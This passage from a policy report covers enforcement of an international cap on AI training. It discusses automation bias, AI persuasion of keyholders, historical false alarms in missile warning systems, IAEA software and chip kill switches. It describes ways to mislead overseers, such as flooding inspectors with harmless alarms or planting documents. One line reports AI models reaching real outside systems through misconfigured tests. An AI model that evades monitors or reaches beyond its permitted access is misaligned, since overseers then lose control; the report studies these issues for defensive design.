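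Disclosure of payments looks more promising, if it covers more than direct aid. If the 2021 study is right, a register of bilateral aid would leave out favours to the countries whose support looks most surprising. The register would also need to include loans, and their terms, from any institution where another treaty member has influence. A country that accepts 17 conditions instead of 21 has gained something even if the loan is no larger. Until the late 1990s, outsiders could not easily have made that comparison, because the IMF kept the details of its programmes secret for years.

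Even a complete register would leave individual cases open to argument. American aid to Jordan more than doubled in 2014, when Jordan joined the Council. But Jordan was also taking in refugees from the war in Syria, which the Obama administration publicly gave as a reason for the increase. Inspectors could treat such a payment as a reason to ask questions, but should not treat it as proof of capture.

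### Threats, and keyholders outside government

Aid figures are a poor measure of coercion because aid continues when a threat to cut it succeeds. The threat shows up in the figures only when a country resists, as Yemen did in 1990 by refusing to support the use of force against Iraq. The American secretary of state, James Baker, told Yemen's ambassador in a note that it was "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States then cut all of its $70 million in aid, and the IMF gave Yemen no programme for six years.

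Other evidence of threats is scattered. In 2017, Donald Trump publicly threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States at the UN over Jerusalem. The IMF study repeats a claim by the journalist John Pilger that the Fund threatened Zimbabwe with harsher loan conditions after Zimbabwe failed to support one resolution against Iraq. Zimbabwe then supported 11 others, but Pilger's account is the only source given for the threat. In the 2021 study, members that dissented did not lose a statistically significant amount of aid or loans on average. This could mean that punishment is rare, or that governments facing a serious threat usually give in.

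The studies also concern countries that need money. The IMF effect appeared only in low- and middle-income countries, whereas states with large computing clusters are more likely to be rich. An attacker would have to pressure them through trade, chip supplies or military protection. Aid figures would not show this pressure, or a bribe to the official who physically holds a key. An engineer who can alter the model serves no fixed term and casts no recorded vote, so researchers would have no obvious period in which to look for a change in income.

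## Experiments on people who oversee automated judgements

A reviewer whom nobody has bribed or threatened can still misjudge what an AI system reports. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which the reviewer acts on a false alarm, such as one against a compliant cluster, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer overlooks a problem because no alarm sounded. Reviewers with the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, reject automated advice even when the evidence shows that it is more reliable than the alternative, so they would dismiss real alarms.

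### Why most alarms would be false

In the invented case, ten of 10,000 clusters are in breach. Suppose the system now detects 99 per cent of breaches, instead of nine out of ten as before, and still raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of compliant clusters. On average, 9.9 of the ten breaches and 99.9 of the 9,990 compliant clusters set off an alarm. That makes about 110 alarms, of which only 9 per cent are correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

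P(breach, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

Catching more breaches barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a system caught every breach, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, because nearly all of them come from the much larger group of compliant clusters. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 50 per cent.

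A second test can raise the share of correct alarms even more, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the first test uses electricity readings and the second is a site visit with the same accuracy. Inspectors visit only the 110 flagged clusters. They confirm 9.8 of the 9.9 true alarms and one of the 100 false ones, so 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct.

A second person who reads the same electricity data adds much less. If a broken meter caused the alarm, both readers see the same wrong number. Suppose misleading data cause four fifths of the false alarms and the first reader's own mistakes cause the rest. Even a second reader who is right 99 per cent of the time can then remove at most one fifth of the false alarms.

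| Check on the 110 alarms | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Independent second test | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Second reader, when bad data cause four fifths of false alarms | 9.8 | 80.1 | 11% |
| Second reader, when bad data cause all false alarms and both readers agree | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |

The same applies if the second reader is another version of the AI model. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, compared several configurations from one model family and cautions that agreement among them is not independent evidence.

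A reviewer who dismissed all 110 alarms unread would be right 91 per cent of the time without the second test, but would miss every breach. If the second test were used, a reviewer who approved every remaining alarm unread would also be right 91 per cent of the time. An inspectorate that judged its staff by overall accuracy could therefore reward reviewers who don't read the alarms.

### An experiment in nine countries

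Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice on a task that fairly junior military staff might perform. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

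Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten more aeroplanes, with part of each one hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to identify each. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and the participant could change the answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn varied three things at random:

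- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested;
- whether the advice was right.

These make eight combinations, and in a ninth condition the participant received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Knowledge and experience of AI had a larger effect. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least, peaked at 25 per cent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

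However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it also counts people who rightly accepted a correction. A fall in switching from 25 to 16 per cent could mean better judgement or more stubbornness. Another analysis suggests better judgement, at least among people who had done badly during practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

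### Cadets and serving soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. At those rates, reviewers facing 100 false alarms would approve about eight if they behaved like the cadets and 18 if they behaved like the public.

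Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they conclude that aversion was the more common failing. This is doubtful because their table seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the table contains 516. They define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

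The difference in automation bias is more reliable. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they probably had more correct answers that bad advice could overturn, yet it overturned them less often. The study cannot show that military training caused the difference, because training was not assigned at random, and the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets weighed advice as an inspectorate would want its staff to. They switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human.

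*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest of these military studies and suggests the opposite. It used a replica of an AI system that helps to select military targets. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced this aversion. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describe what appears to be the same work. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, and they warn that this is a single study.

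Preferring a human source is a mistake only if the AI's information is at least as good. Explanations that make people approve more strikes do not necessarily make them approve the right ones. The result shows that a designer cannot assume military reviewers will defer to a machine.

Studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias also appear to depend on the interface and on whether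 people are held accountable.

Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The second test in the invented case might therefore change the main problem from staff dismissing real alarms to staff approving false ones.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

In both aeroplane experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Staff at an inspectorate would more naturally see the advice first, because they would open a file after the system had flagged it. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias among such staff.

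*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives some idea of the harm that seeing an AI model's judgement early can do. It compared raters who worked alone with raters who had various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, seeing its judgement along with its evidence and reasoning cut raters' odds of a correct answer by 54 per cent compared with working alone. A rater who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone would then be right 52 per cent of the time. Showing the judgement with a confidence level reduced the odds by 30 per cent. Raters who saw only the judgement, or who had other help without it, did slightly worse than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

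A persuasive explanation can make a wrong alarm harder to reject. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgements with an AI system that they knew was usually right, and concludes that it is not easy to give such people useful help.

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the system's. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people working with algorithms performed better when asked for a preliminary decision. None of these studies compared second human readers who knew the first reader's verdict with those who did not, so it is still a reasonable guess that blind second readings would help an inspectorate.

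Hiding the score achieves little if reviewers see only flagged clusters. The inspectorate could mix the 110 flagged clusters with 110 unflagged ones and not tell staff which are which. This would double their work and almost never uncover a missed breach, but it would make them judge the evidence for themselves.

Selection causes a further problem when the system passes on only its preferred answer. War on the Rocks (2026), in a commentary on military targeting, calls this a "triage trap". The commander never sees the alternatives, whereas in ordinary automation bias the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Keyholders who receive only the inspectorate's final summary would also not see the alternatives.

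### When an AI system argues the case

Keyholders would also hear arguments from interested parties. A developer under suspicion could use AI to argue that an alarm is false, and a hostile state could use it to argue for a wrongful order. A keyholder persuaded by either argument would have made an error but would not have been captured.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The preprint first appeared in June 2026, and a later version adds a follow-up survey.

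Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. About eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

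The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

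It is unclear how much of this applies to trained keyholders. The participants were paid survey-takers giving opinions on public policy, whereas a keyholder would answer a largely factual question, with advisers, government instructions and some means of checking claims. AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The study does not show that AI could talk a well-briefed official into ignoring good evidence.

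AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. This is little reassurance here, because an attacker needs to mislead a keyholder only until the order is signed or the training run is finished.

An attacker could also study five publicly known keyholders and tailor messages to each one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether tailoring helps. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

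The results suggest that, as a simple precaution, a treaty could limit the length of submissions to keyholders, require sources for factual claims and allow time to check them. The length limit might remove AI's advantage over a skilled human advocate, but the restricted model was still as persuasive as coached debating champions, so checking the claims would matter more.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

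Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the officials who chose a system to the employees who operate it.

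One of Green's examples is police use of facial recognition. Officers in London judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

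Governments that join a treaty might accept an enforcement system in which only 9 per cent of alarms are correct, because inspectors have to confirm each alarm. If an inspector then approved a wrongful shutdown, those governments could blame the inspector and keep the system.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers need training, time and real authority to refuse. Green accepts that training reduces some automation bias but cites evidence that training does not eliminate it. The West Point results fit both views, since cadets made fewer errors than the public but still made some.

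The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of time. In the aeroplane task, people switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and aircraft that were harder to see. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, and more time with the same data might not change that. Time is more useful when reviewers spend it gathering new evidence, such as from a site visit, because they can then make a second, independent test.

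Giving people the authority to refuse has also had mixed results. American judges could override risk scores, and often did so to detain people the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. By contrast, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. War on the Rocks similarly argues that an institution's doctrine and evaluation criteria determine whether staff treat judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. An inspector who has the legal right to dismiss an alarm may not do so if each dismissal delays their promotion.

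Green would keep humans involved in some decisions, but he wants an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, show that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. He would also give algorithms a larger role where they are reliable and the decision needs little discretion. A well-tested system could help to settle whether a cluster exceeded the cap, which is mostly a factual question, but people should decide whether to stop a cluster that also serves a hospital, because that requires discretion.

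One part of his argument holds even if reviewers become very good. Perfect oversight of an unjust system would only make the system harder to challenge. If a powerful state had secured an exemption for its own companies when the treaty was written, careful inspectors would apply it correctly every time.

### From laboratory tasks to real orders

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial checking tasks. The aeroplane experiments are of the second kind. Participants had seconds to answer and faced no consequences for mistakes, and the AI's advice was wrong about half the time. A keyholder, by contrast, might receive one order a year, have several days to consider it and then have to defend the decision to a government.

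More time and greater responsibility should make people more careful, but fear of blame could make them refuse every order. The stronger aversion among Israeli personnel when collateral damage was high might suggest this. The experiments also tested individuals, whereas keyholders would consult colleagues and follow instructions. The error rates from these studies are therefore not safe estimates for an enforcing system. The warning that a confident, well-explained mistake can mislead people is more likely to apply to such a system, because it does not depend on a particular error rate.

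Real operations would produce too few cases to fill the gap. Suppose an inspectorate receives ten true alarms a year and its staff wrongly dismiss 10 per cent of them. The staff would have a 35 per cent chance of dismissing none in a given year, and if they did dismiss a true alarm, they might never find out. Inserting 200 invented breaches into the normal flow of alarms would measure their error rate to within about four percentage points. Testing keyholders this way would be harder, because an order realistic enough to test a government could also start a crisis.

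## Operating records of automated warning, monitoring and chip controls

Crews who watch for nuclear attack work under the conditions that the experiments left out. Their computers flag something odd several times a day, no real attack has ever come, and either missing an attack or believing a false alarm could be catastrophic. After some false alarms, official inquiries recorded what the computers had shown, how long people had to decide and what they did.

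### Test data and a 46-cent chip

NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, has a complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Around 1980, its satellites would detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and its ground radars would detect the missile minutes later. The two methods relied on different physics, so the same thing was unlikely to cause errors in both. NORAD's computers analysed most of the data and sent the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

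*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), reports that command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors from January 1979 to June 1980, almost seven a day. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went to a higher level, which brought in senior officers, and none reached the level that would have included the president. One of the four involved Soviet missiles launched for training. None of the alarms was a real attack, so a crew that dismissed them all without checking would have made no errors.

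On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says that somebody had accidentally fed a test scenario into the computers that handled live warnings. Neither official report on the incident describes what the operators did. Press accounts say that fighters took off, and that within about six minutes officers had checked with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. Expert operators still make containment errors. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that misconfigured tests had let their models reach real outside systems.

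NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to show that its lines were working. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The next failure occurred in June 1980, when a chip that cost 46 cents, as GAO told Congress in 1985, failed and began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random.

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and his staff telephoned NORAD, which had seen no launches. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The satellites and one type of radar, which also reported to the posts directly, showed nothing. The numbers on the screens differed from post to post and followed no pattern that an attack would produce.

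The Pentagon's duty officer then called a higher-level conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. The call itself triggered standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

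Officials disagreed about how dangerous this was. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because starting engines was a precaution and an attack would have needed many more decisions by senior leaders. GAO wrote in its 1981 report that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in its 1985 testimony it described American forces as "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right, because the senators were judging the risk that the United States would launch, but Soviet observers might have seen the bombers starting up and taken precautions of their own.

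An enforcing system could easily repeat the design mistake. If its routine "all clear" message is a stop order with the number of clusters set to zero, one bad component can turn it into a real stop order. NORAD gave its line checks a different format and added a display of outgoing messages, which its staff had previously been unable to see. SAC's duty officer received new instructions to compare NORAD's report with the sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Keyholders would likewise need to see some of the original data directly.

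Hart and Goldwater also asked, but did not answer, whether the crews could have handled a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data. A developer planning a breach might create the same problem for the inspectorate by setting off harmless alarms for several weeks first, until its staff stopped taking them seriously.

In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring after the repairs and that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those of other commands. A mismatch between two screens could therefore mean a fault or just different software, which made comparing screens a weaker check.

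### Petrov's guess

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He had only minutes, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour and Soviet leaders would need part of that time to decide on a response.

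Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radars could not yet have detected a missile that far away, so the lack of radar confirmation was at first little evidence against an attack. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

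This case is less well documented than the American ones. The Soviet government published no inquiry, and the story rests mainly on what Petrov and a former commander, Yuri Votintsev, said years later. Petrov said he had thought the odds of a false alarm were about even. His main reason for doubting the warning was a guess that a real American attack would be massive. The same reasoning would have supported a false alarm that showed a mass attack, as the test data at NORAD did in 1979.

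### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

The American Patriot air-defence system can identify incoming missiles and fire at them almost automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's crew had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared, because their main communications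 equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. American investigators found that the system had again misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

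The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in this war the allies flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Two of the 11 targets it engaged were friendly aircraft, or almost one in five, even though those losses amounted to only about one in 20,000 sorties. The share of mistaken engagements was high because there were so few real targets, and rare breaches had the same effect in the invented case.

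| Case | Fault | Time to decide | Independent evidence | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data in the live computers | Minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Took precautions, then stood down |
| NORAD and SAC, June 1980 | Faulty chip changed zeros to 2s | Minutes | Direct sensor reports, and screens that disagreed | Started bomber engines, then stood down |
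| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds taken for rockets | Minutes | None at first | Reported a false alarm |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Jet classified as a missile | About one minute | No transponder reply and no view of the wider network | Fired |

The American crews in 1980 could consult a second source within minutes. The Patriot crew had no such source and too little time to consult one, and their only additional check, the transponder query, seemed to confirm the error. Petrov also had no second source, and he was right partly by luck.

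Enforcing a cap on AI training would rarely require decisions that fast. The largest training runs last for weeks, so an inspectorate could usually visit a site or check an independent meter before anyone stops a cluster. Designers would put keyholders under the same time pressure as the Patriot crew if they let the system act automatically whenever keyholders failed to respond within a few minutes.

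### What software does at two nuclear watchdogs

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the test-ban treaty's monitoring rules, already runs a worldwide network of stations that record earthquakes, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Its software picks out signals and combines them into lists of possible events within hours. Human analysts then correct the lists, delete false events, add missed ones and publish a reviewed bulletin.

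American contractors wrote much of the CTBTO's original software for a prototype data centre in Virginia. A newer statistical program, NET-VISA, came out of work with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The CTBTO therefore depends on American suppliers to some extent, but a member state that suspects an algorithm is biased can obtain the raw data and use its own software to look for events the algorithm missed. Member states also make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

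The IAEA can share less because it holds confidential information about its members' nuclear sites. Its inspectors check what governments declare, and groups of analysts compare the declarations with everything else the agency knows about each country. In 2017 its safeguards staff worked in 182 states and conducted more than 2,000 inspections.

From 2015 to 2018 the IAEA replaced the computer systems behind its safeguards work in a project called Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC). The IAEA (2018) announced that the project had cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications. Staff can now analyse a government's declaration as soon as it arrives. The new software also raised the number of open-source items, such as published articles, that the agency collects each year from tens of thousands to 140 million. *The Modernization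 of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by IAEA employees Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes the new applications as custom-developed replacements for 20-year-old mainframe technology.

About 380,000 items arrive every day, or 140 million a year. No staff could read them all, so software must choose what the analysts see, which creates the same risk of a triage trap as in military targeting.

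Claude, Coyne and Calle (2017), in *Data Fusion at Scale*, write that the IAEA developed an analytical tool called the Collaborative Analysis Platform to apply structured methods of analysis to information from all sources. An IAEA symposium abstract, *Detection of undeclared nuclear material and activities using the Collaborative Analysis Platform*, describes a set of techniques, tested in operation, for finding undeclared nuclear sites.

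National support programmes and other partners also help the IAEA with its equipment and methods. In the foreword to the *D&IS Programme*, which sets out its development plans, the agency calls their help crucial across a range of technical work. UNSCOM's camera relays showed the risk of such help.

### Did Palantir steer the findings on Iran?

Peter Thiel, a supporter of Donald Trump, founded the American data-analysis company Palantir with partners and CIA funding. The most detailed account of its work for the IAEA is Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), which cites officials familiar with the programme and IAEA documents. According to Bloomberg, Palantir spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the inspectors, and this software became the analytical core of Mosaic. It turned databases into maps of the links between people,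 places and nuclear material, and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, of which Iran had received 60 since the nuclear deal took effect in 2016.

The IAEA's announcement, made in the same month, does not mention Palantir, but the agency's staff could have written more than 20 applications and still used a commercial product for one important part of the analysis. The IAEA did not deny Palantir's involvement to Bloomberg; its spokesman said only that the data-mining programme ran in a secure environment and within the agency's legal framework.

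Later accounts described a larger role for Palantir. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Klarenberg (2025) wrote in *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* that Palantir had created MOSAIC. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) described the $50 million project as a contract with Palantir. But €41 million was worth almost $50 million in 2018, so the $50 million figure appears to be the cost of the entire project, including the work of the 150 in-house professionals, and does not show how much Palantir received.

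A stronger claim is that the software shaped the IAEA report that preceded the war. TRANSCEND's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* repeats a claim by another outlet, DD Geopolitics, that Mosaic had flagged anomalies at two Iranian sites, Fordow and Lavisan-Shian. The quoted passage dates the IAEA Board's resolution to 6 June, six days too early. A bigger problem is that both sites were already known without the help of an algorithm. American, British and French leaders had revealed the Fordow enrichment plant in 2009, and inspectors had taken samples at Lavisan-Shian in 2004.

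Byline Times (2026) repeated in March that Palantir had informed the assessments that preceded the 2025 strikes, and added that the company was profiting from the conflict with Iran by supplying AI targeting. If so, Palantir had a conflict of interest that could have given it a motive to steer the findings, though that is not evidence that anyone steered them. An inspectorate should avoid a supplier that also sells targeting software to one side.

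Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reportedly rejected the idea in October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI tools filter and order information while the agency's men and women inspect and draw conclusions, but it is an AI-generated summary of a UN meeting and so a poor source for an exact quotation. The UN's own extracts from his 29 October press conference, in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), do not mention Palantir.

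Software that helps choose which sites inspectors visit influences what they can find, however carefully they judge the evidence afterwards. Andreas Persbo, who ran Vertic, a London organisation that advises governments on verification, told Bloomberg that one false assumption could produce a false result: "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real."

An attacker could also exploit this without controlling the supplier. In 2018 Israel said it had taken 55,000 files and 183 CDs of Iranian nuclear records from Tehran. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, warned that even a little false information in such a collection could trigger a flurry of unnecessary inspections and wreck the nuclear deal, though he did not show that any file was false. A state that wanted to misdirect an AI-assisted inspectorate might find it easier to plant documents than to corrupt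 the model.

The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Palantir helped organise information and plan inspections, but it does not show that the company's software determined what the IAEA concluded about Iran. The suspicion has still harmed the agency. As early as 2018, Russia's envoy for non-proliferation said that the agency's growing powers were justified only if its work stayed objective and depoliticised, and the Non-Aligned group of countries said that the agency's credibility was at stake. In June 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Press Conference* in Geneva, a journalist asked Grossi whether the 2025 report had created serious problems of trust. He replied that the agency's work was impartial and technical.

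The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* argues that a state found in breach should resolve the outstanding questions instead of discrediting the agency, because accusations against the agency damage the procedures for settling suspicions. The advice is reasonable, but following it requires the state to trust an analysis it cannot examine. An AI inspectorate could make the advice easier to accept by logging the source of each lead and the evidence that later confirmed it, and by showing the log to reviewers from several states.

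### Chip controls that barely exist

Controls on AI chips have a much shorter record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already hold billing records that show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips and built-in ways to stop the chips, are the least developed. By one estimate the paper cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely.

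Existing rules rely on companies' own figures. The European Union applies extra duties to AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Ansari finds that the EU has no independent technical way to check what developers report. The United States, whose reporting order President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Britain, whose scheme is voluntary, also lack one.

Classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a classifier would mislabel about 500 of the 10,000 clusters in the invented case. It would also determine only whether a cluster was training AI, which is usually legal. No published study has measured how often power readings alone produce false alarms, so the 1 per cent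 false-alarm rate in the invented case is an assumption, and a real system might do much worse.

### The H20 and the missing kill switch

The best evidence of how governments react to chip controls is China's response to a suspected control in the H20 AI chip, though the control may never have existed. The American company Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export rules. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July, about two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip.

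The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025. It would have required a way to verify the location of advanced exported chips within six months of becoming law, and required sellers to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. The bill had not become law when China summoned Nvidia. As introduced, it called for a study of further security mechanisms but did not require a remote off switch.

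Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access or control. In a post entitled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued that chips should never contain such controls, because hackers and hostile states would try to use them. A treaty that relied on a stop circuit would need the cooperation of a manufacturer that had publicly called the idea dangerous. A declared circuit controlled by several states would be less sinister than a secret one, but Reber's concern about hackers would still apply.

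Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. The sales figures do not show how much each motive mattered.

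A government can have good reason to refuse foreign chips without proof that they can be shut down from abroad. Suppose a foreign shutdown during a crisis would do a country 20 times as much harm as the benefit it gets from using foreign chips instead of its own. Refusing the chips is then the better choice if the government puts the chance of such a shutdown above 1 in 20. Nvidia could lower that estimate by publishing designs or inviting inspection, but it could hardly reduce it to zero, because the relevant circuitry could be very small. Ansari describes a proposed security block that would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, which is less than a two-millionth of the 80 billion on the H100, a comparable Nvidia chip.

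The antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays give the suspicion some basis. It also undermines controls that a treaty openly requires. If a country rejects every chip with the agreed circuit and builds its own without it, the circuit has no effect there. To include such a country, drafters would have to let its engineers examine the circuit's design and manufacture, even if the original supplier was honest.

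### Checking where a chip is

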